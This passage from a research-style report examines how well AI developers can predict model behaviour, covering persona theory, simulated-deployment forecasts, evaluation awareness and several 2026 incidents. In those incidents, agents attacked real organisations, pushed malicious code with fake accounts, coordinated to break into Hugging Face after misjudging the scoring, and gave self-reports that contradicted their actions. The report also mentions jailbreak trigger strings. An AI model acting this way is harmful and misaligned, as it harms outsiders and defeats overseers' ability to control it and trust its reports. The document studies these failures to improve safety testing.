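If this is right, training on the same code should do less damage when there is an innocent reason for it. Betley and colleagues tested this by changing the users' messages to ask for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code stayed the same, but the broad misbehaviour disappeared. By the odds rule, an honest teacher and a malicious programmer would both supply the code here, so the examples are not evidence for one over the other. Other researchers have since developed this into a general method called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to the difference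 between praising a child for bullying and praising one for playing a bully in a school play.

### Explaining behaviour and predicting it

Marks and colleagues published their theory a year after the discovery of emergent misalignment, so the theory did not predict it. They drew on earlier work about language models as simulators of characters. The experts who were surprised by the discovery already had access to that work, so the theory may seem obvious only in hindsight.

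Better evidence comes from inside the models. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger after training of this kind. The pattern also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. The model misbehaved more when the researchers strengthened the pattern and less when they weakened it. This suggests that the training brought out a type of character the model had already learned, as the theory predicts.

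Marks and colleagues also discuss behaviour that doesn't look like any character's:

- Unusual mistakes. Models that are good at mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or miscounted the letters in "strawberry".
- Self-contradiction. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out privately that it does, then told the user that it was incorrect, and then that it was correct.
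- Meaningless trigger strings. Researchers have found sequences of near-gibberish that cause a model to comply with harmful requests. No human character would be persuaded by them.

They reply that the model is still trying to portray the Assistant in these cases but doing it badly, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water might have a scientist character get it wrong. This is plausible for each example, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since human-like behaviour supports it and strange behaviour can always be explained as a poor portrayal. Users who expect the model to do arithmetic like a competent person will be misled by the claim about 9.11 either way, so the distinction matters little to them.

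Researchers also debate how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. At one extreme, the language model is like an alien actor with its own aims, who could drop the role at any time. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character, and only the character has goals. Marks and colleagues describe several positions in between. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch personas whenever a user seems bored. The system as a whole would be trying to hold the user's attention even though none of the personas were, so a user who understood each persona perfectly would still miss this.

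Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is right. They also expect that much more post-training could give models goals that do not come from any persona. Even if the Assistant persona explains all of a model's behaviour, it may vary between conversations. For example, a long series of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests can lead a model to comply with the next one. On this theory, the model complies because the examples have changed the character it portrays.

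### Does character training carry over to new situations?

If models learn how AI systems behave from what they read, as the theory holds, stories about well-behaved AI should improve the models' behaviour. In early 2026, Tice and colleagues found that they did, but did not test this on leading models or in realistic agent tasks.

In March, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a larger trial. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another on the same number about AI systems that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training. On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the version trained on good behaviour did best and the one trained on bad behaviour did worst, as expected.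 In more realistic chats, the two versions trained on extra documents did about equally well on most tests, and at least as well as the third. On one of these tests, the version trained on bad behaviour behaved best. In agent tasks, the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

Two months later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, reported much better results at Anthropic. They used fictional scenarios that tempt an AI agent to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22% of the time. The researchers first tried the most direct solution, which was to train it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted:

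| Extra training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of resisting temptation | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discuss ethical reasons | about 3% |
| About three times as much material with reasons | about 1% |

They then tried examples less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, so the AI itself was never tempted. These worked as well as the largest set of direct examples, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate of misconduct was 19%.

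The two methods differed most outside the test. Training on the advice examples reduced misconduct in a separate, broader set of automated audits, while training on test-like scenarios did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer training. Training on test-like scenarios therefore made the test a worse guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere.

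In one experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and fiction about admirable AI characters cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and the benefit lasted through later training.

The OpenAI and Anthropic results are less contradictory than they look, because the companies used different methods. Anthropic used documents that described Claude's character in detail and stories that often included a character's reasons and feelings, followed by training on chats. OpenAI used existing documents about AI systems choosing between good and bad actions, and its later training was mostly in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The companies also used different models and tests. At the least, the difference in results shows that "train it on good role models" is too vague an instruction for people to predict the outcome.

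OpenAI also says that this kind of training may make models better at recognising tests instead of making them behave better. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited number of situations and that a score of zero does not guarantee safety. They did not measure whether people became better at predicting Claude.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) is less encouraging. Lindsey, who helped write the persona selection model and leads related work at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

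This is compatible with the results in May, when Kutasov and colleagues showed that reasons and stories carry over to new situations better than drilling. A method can do better than drilling and still fail in many new situations. Their experiments also used older models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, while Lindsey was writing after another half-year of experience with more capable ones. Lindsey made a general judgement and gave no failure rate.

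Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude. A company that gives Claude a new name and role in its product therefore can't assume that Claude will still behave like the character the company has read about.

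## Forecasts before release compared with behaviour afterwards

A developer can check how well it understands a new model by forecasting how often the model will misbehave, then comparing the forecast with what happens after release. In June 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reported a large trial of this at OpenAI.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

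Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and add any to the list of known ones.
4. Have another language model grade every reply for each behaviour on the list. The rates it finds are the forecast.
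5. After release, grade real conversations with the same instructions and compare the rates.

If 12 of 100,000 replayed replies contain hateful content, for example, the forecast is that 12 in every 100,000 real replies will too.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 behaviours, made up of 11 kinds of harmful content and nine other problems, such as inventing a tool's results.

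Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team made the others after the results were available. It filed its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then made the simulation more realistic and filed new ones on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, which the team made after the release.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

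The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 comparisons, the real rate of a kind of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got it right in seven.

Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts were ties. No model failed the prompts about extremism, so that test could not detect any change. Nine of the 13 comparisons were retrospective. In the four blind comparisons, the simulation was right every time and the difficult prompts were right twice. When rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in eight of 14 comparisons and the difficult prompts in nine, so neither did much better than chance.

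Predicting the actual rates was harder. These are six of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
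| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases. The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted almost all of that rise. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Calculator hacking was 21 times more common than forecast.

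Forecasters can also skip the simulation and assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their simulation would beat this forecast, but overall it did not. Although the simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, its average score was slightly worse.

The scoring method partly explains this. It penalises forecasts that make the observed number of failures unlikely. For a rare behaviour with actual rate *r* and forecast *p*, the penalty is approximately

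*r* ln(*r*/*p*) − *r* + *p*

If the forecast is half the actual rate, this comes to about 0.19*r*, so the same mistake counts 100 times as much for a behaviour that is 100 times as common. Two common behaviours therefore had a large effect on the result. The simulation's advantage on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its disadvantage on fabricated facts. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining gap, but the simulation would still have been slightly behind without it.

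The simulation was closer to the new rate than the old rate was for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation because it includes only behaviours for which the old rate was wrong by at least that factor, and nobody knows before release which behaviours those will be. Still, developers most need to foresee large changes, and using the old rate as the forecast can never predict them.

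The team also found two mistakes in its analysis, both of which had made the simulation look better. One was a typing error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268. The other had weakened the forecasts based on difficult prompts. With both corrected, the simulation beat the difficult prompts on six of the nine kinds of content, down from eight. The simulation still had the better average score, but the researchers say this result no longer counts as confirming their hypothesis, because they made the corrections after seeing the data.

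### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. After release, the team could separate these causes by comparing three rates for GPT-5.4:

- its actual rate with real users
- its rate when it replayed its own real conversations
- its rate when it replayed GPT-5.2's conversations, which was the original forecast

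The first two rates come from the same conversations, so any difference between them is due to the simulated environment. Any difference between the last two is due to the conversations, because the environment is the same.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without those errors, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the version that serves real users. They have since fixed this. The finding is encouraging because a developer can improve its software more easily than it can predict what people will ask.

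However, the four models were closely related, and people used them in similar ways. The researchers warn that their results may not hold if a new model can do something its predecessors could not. Rates also changed from week to week while a single model was in service, and for a typical behaviour they varied more during that time than they changed between that model and the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. The team now thinks it should have used only the most recent conversations.

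The simulation can also reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the simulated replies would have found it before release. The team found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. It concluded that any kind it had missed occurs in less than about three replies in 100,000. This limit assumes that the search always detects a behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and the only evidence for that comes from one fairly common behaviour.

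The comparison also depends on the grader. If the grader misses some kind of deception both before and after release, the forecast will match the measured rate, but both will be wrong. Several of the graders read the model's written reasoning to judge whether it meant to deceive, so they would become less useful if future models' reasoning didn't mention their intentions.

### Simulating agents

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change things outside the conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems to see whether it deletes files could cause the harm the test was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model write the response each tool would have given.

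The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge, also a language model, saw a real ending and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a collection of past tool responses, and read-only access to online services. After that, the judge picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

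A simulated response can look real and still be wrong. If an agent tries to delete a file, the simulator might report success when the real system would have refused. Better evidence than the judge's opinion comes from GPT-5.4's replays of its own sessions, in which its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. The team also made forecasts for GPT-5.5 before its release, but the paper doesn't compare them with the model's behaviour afterwards.

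*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simpler version for customer service agents. This version could run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, and it caught failed tool calls before customers encountered them. But any tool that could change a record returned a made-up response, so the tests could not show how the agent's actions would affect the company's real systems.

### Can models tell that they are being tested?

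Deployment simulation also has the advantage of looking much less like a test than ordinary evaluations do. To measure evaluation awareness, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was a test or real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor it.

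| Material | Labelled a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (software repairs) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The model labelled at least 98.9% of every group of conventional tests as tests. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

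A model might still be able to tell real and simulated conversations apart, even though the figures for the two were similar. The researchers asked whether each conversation was a test, not whether it was a replay. GPT-5.2 was also replaying its own conversations, whereas a new model would be given conversations containing an older model's replies.

Which model wrote those earlier replies can affect how realistic a conversation looks. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had six models judge conversations written by one another. All six judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to look the most like real use. Which model had written the conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in the judgements, and it still accounted for 8% to 11% after another model had rewritten up to nine of the final messages.

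The same researchers found that newer models are better at recognising tests. They tested 12 models on 746 conversations and measured how often each ranked a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

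### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) sent each of 55 harmful requests to the open model Qwen3-32B 500 times. The model refused 35% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 43% when its reasoning treated the request as the user's test of its abilities, and 80% when its reasoning treated the request as the user's test of its limits.

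These figures don't show that suspecting a test made the model refuse, because a request that looks more dangerous may produce both the suspicion and the refusal. The researchers had also picked the requests that made the model mention tests most often. In a further experiment, inserting sentences about being tested into the model's reasoning changed how often it refused, but the paper is inconsistent about which kind of sentence increased refusals.

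Other researchers disagree about the size and direction of the effect. Models might behave worse in a test if nothing seems to be at stake. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, by Abdelnabi and Salem, reports that some models comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seem absent. The effect may also be small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which adding remarks about being tested to open models' reasoning, or removing them, had at most a small effect on their answers.

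But the effect seems to matter for some leading models. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* discusses an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed activity patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to suspecting a fake scenario. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, which suggests that ordinary tests had made it look safer than it was. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a formal assessment of one leading model because it mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

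Developers can't solve the problem just by checking whether a model mentions a test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write Python code in a slightly different style during tests. After they removed every remark about tests from one model's reasoning, its behaviour in tests and in real use still differed by seven percentage points. In a smaller model, the difference was 65 points. Ordinary models have not had this training, so the experiment shows only that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

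OpenAI had the same difficulty with its model o3. During training that was meant to improve its general abilities and included no alignment tests, the share of alignment tests in which o3 said it was being tested rose from 2% to about 21%. In one test that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming then fell from 55% of runs to 3% by release, and misconduct fell from 95% to under 1%. OpenAI could not tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing about oversight.

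The effect varies too much in size and direction between models for a developer to apply a standard correction to its test results. Replaying real conversations avoids much of the problem, but only for behaviour common enough to appear in them. Tests of rare, serious misconduct usually need invented scenarios, which models most easily recognise as tests.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't use OpenAI's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The collection is dated, and many of the conversations are very short. In the sample of about 100,000, 3% contained only a greeting.

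Forecasts made with WildChat were less accurate than those made with recent private data, but still useful. In the main paper, which covers three models, the average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with the private data. About 64% of the time, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. Testing with WildChat also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although the old conversations contained no examples of it.

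Across five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that forecasts based on WildChat had errors about 37 times larger for six behaviours linked to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, than for other behaviours. This is hard to reconcile with an overall average error of 2.4, so the 37-fold figure may reflect a few extreme misses or a different way of averaging. Either way, old chats are a poor basis for forecasting what agents will do.

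Outside evaluators also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. But the error for one behaviour, presenting uncertain information as certain, roughly tripled.

An outside evaluator could therefore use WildChat to look for common problems in ordinary chats and to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also appeared in a ranking based on Anthropic's automated audits, and the two rankings put them in almost the same order. However, the judge was an OpenAI model, which might have favoured models trained under the same policies.

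The evaluator would still need the developer's help to check the forecasts. Sheahan and Carroll could measure their errors only because they had OpenAI's private data, and nobody has shown that WildChat works equally well for other companies' models. Developers could publish the actual rates after release, or test newer public collections against their own records.

### The safety record of driverless taxis

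Driverless taxis have a much narrower job than chatbots. They carry passengers around a limited number of cities. A crash is fairly easy to define, and the taxis can be compared with human drivers on the same roads.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared human drivers with Waymo's driverless taxis. Driverless car companies have to report many minor incidents that a human driver would never mention to the police. The researchers, who work at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Only 22% of incidents were clearly or possibly serious enough to report.

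On this measure, Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers in the same areas and years. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over Waymo's roughly 50 million driverless miles, that is about 64 crashes, compared with about 203 for human drivers over the same distance.

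Even when an AI does a narrow job, a rate measured in one place can be a poor forecast for another. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. Someone using the Phoenix result to forecast San Francisco would have expected the cars to crash 24% as often as people, but the real figure was 65%, or 2.7 times as high.

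Waymo's own figures cover more driving. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that by September 2026 the cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver and had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) puts the reduction at 82%. Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026. Loupia cautions that the result depends on the method of comparison. But with this many crashes, chance alone could not explain such a large difference.

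Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. At the 2013 US rate, there would have been about three deaths over the same distance with human drivers, so a difference of one or two fatal crashes could make the cars look much safer or more dangerous. Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). This is a good sign, but deaths may not fall by the same proportion.

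These are records of what happened after the cars entered service, not forecasts. They predict the next million miles in the same cities better than any test drive could, as long as the software and the roads stay much the same.

### Single cases and new uses

Deployment simulation predicts only how often a behaviour will occur. At GPT-5.4's actual rate of lying about tools, someone who received 20 replies a day would encounter about 15 such lies a year, but would not know which replies to distrust. Their own total may also differ from this average, since a person who only asks for poems may never see such a lie, while someone who relies on web searches may see many more than 15.

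Developers could make the forecasts more specific by calculating a separate rate for each kind of request. A sample of 200,000 replies would contain about 400 lies about tools, enough to compare a few kinds of request. At GPT-5.4's actual rate, it would contain only about 70 cases of calculator hacking, too few to measure a rate for most kinds of request. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

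New uses are a bigger problem, because old conversations contain only what people asked of the old model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that records of past work omit both the requests that users never made because the system was too slow and the difficult tasks that staff sent elsewhere. If a new model can work alone for a day, people will give it day-long jobs, which a replay of last month's traffic won't include. After problems with a model that worked for long periods, OpenAI concluded that tests should match the length of real tasks as well as their content.

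Williams and colleagues simulated only one reply at a time. In early experiments, simulating several replies didn't noticeably improve their forecasts for chats. This may not hold for long agent tasks, because small differences can build up from step to step, as they do in imitation learning.

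## Cases in which tested systems surprised their developers

Developers have discovered some gaps in their tests only when a model they had already tested did something they had not expected.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked the update. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests looked mainly at what malicious users could do with the model, and experienced staff talked to it. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of people.

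The automated tests generally looked good, and the users liked the new version. Some staff said the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI trusted the measurements and released the update, expecting a fairly subtle change.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

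Its early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial on their own but together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. One of the changes rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time. In Fortune (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company's published rules for model behaviour had a whole section against sycophancy. Adding more users to the A/B test would probably not have helped, because the test measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery.

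### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

In 2026, developers failed to foresee how models would behave during the tests themselves. In a common type of cybersecurity test, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during such tests. A fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident.

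The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. They also ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's products. Anthropic describes what each model did:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a company's database.
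- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs.
- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, then broke into an unrelated system nearby.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also entered an outside system. It had tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task didn't work.

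In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the faulty set-up. The models kept calling their surroundings a simulation, so they seemed to have attacked real systems by mistake. In September, the company said it should not have relied only on what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgement for only 1% of its actions during the incident. The researchers also replayed the moment when it was about to commit to publishing the code, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. It said the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. Telling it outright that the system was on the public internet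 stopped it from using that route, although in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The internal research model seemed more reassuring because it eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's July statement, in which the company called this the behaviour it most wanted to see. But when the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to reach an even chance of stopping. If the decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is true, so the one good outcome is weak evidence of what the model would do next time.

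Anthropic had seen milder versions of this conduct before. In a simulated business, for example, Claude Fable 5 had found reasons to fix prices after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic had never tested its models in a cybersecurity exercise that showed signs of being both simulated and real and that could not be solved using only the permitted targets.

Alignment tests had also given a faint warning about Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained two versions, only one of them on tasks meant to teach it limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The version without this training scored slightly worse on alignment, but within the normal variation between training runs, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers this a mistake. As OpenAI had with GPT-4o, it gave more weight to clear evidence that people preferred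 the model than to a weak sign of trouble.

### OpenAI's agents and the message board

OpenAI's incident in July 2026 involved far more agents. The company was running a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of them, each supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

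Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had got them. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

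Only a test with many agents, impossible tasks and some means of communication could have revealed this, since agents can pick up cheating from one another, as Vaid found. Anthropic later built a simplified copy of the situation, in which a single agent could find notes left by others. None of its eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat attacked it in 38% of runs. Cheating learned in training is therefore a plausible cause of what OpenAI's agents did, though not a proven one.

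The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI systems, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important beyond what they noted. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked them to look only at events up to 13 July. Their account is therefore better evidence of what the agents did that week than of how training led the agents to do it.

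### Replaying the British incident

The British institute AISI had its own incident in July. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission, according to AISI (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those were among the 43 runs by Mythos 5. This time the internet connection was deliberate. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

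To find out why, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their own work, and the researchers edited the summary Mythos 5 would have had just before it submitted the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or questioned it.

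With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But even with all 16, it attacked in every replay in which the researchers let it continue. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have behaved better partly because it more often suspected it was in an alignment test.

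The researchers also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. Anthropic had built its own replica, and the two give very different rates for the same models:

| Model | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
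| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Anthropic counted more kinds of conduct, including faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke misconduct. Mythos 5 was the worst of the four in both tests, but neither test gives a failure rate that a user could apply to other work. In Anthropic's replica, the models took severely harmful actions only after correctly concluding that something about the situation was fake.

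Models can also get the same low score for different reasons. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's scenarios, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5's score would therefore be a less reliable guide than Opus 5.5's to how the model would behave if attacks became easier.

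### Predicting a system by questioning it

Asking Mythos 5 what it would do, as a person might ask a colleague, gave misleading predictions in the British replays. Its answers indicated that it would stop in most of the heavily edited cases, and each of those predictions was wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about its training needed to check this.

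The models' answers also depended on how they were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. In Anthropic's experiments, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked ordinary follow-up questions, and 27% when told that its answer was a private note that operators would not read.

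Nick Chater and Simon Myers say that people keep each other honest about their reasons by pointing out contradictions and asking what would happen if the facts changed. Anthropic's researchers tried both. When Mythos 5 admitted that its actions might do harm, they asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. They also asked the internal research model whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it then continued with the task, usually arguing that the target was simulated.

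Questioning worked better with Opus 4.7. It usually said that the company it was attacking was real, but that it had permission. Later experiments were consistent with this explanation: more evidence that the company was real made no difference, while a notice forbidding access cut the rate of contact with the company's systems from about 69% to 23%. When researchers asked who had given permission, the model always admitted that nobody had. A user could have learned something useful by asking this in advance, but would have had to think of asking about permission rather than whether the company was real.

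Reading a model's reasoning has the same weakness as asking the model questions. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of them.

### Familiar failings

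Much of this conduct looks human. Järviniemi and colleagues call it "motivated reasoning", psychologists' term for arguing towards the conclusion one wants. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would make it acceptable to continue. Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge possible harm once it had committed to its plan, as people often do. The gap between judgement and action has a human parallel in Milgram's experiment, where far more volunteers gave the highest shock than his students had predicted.

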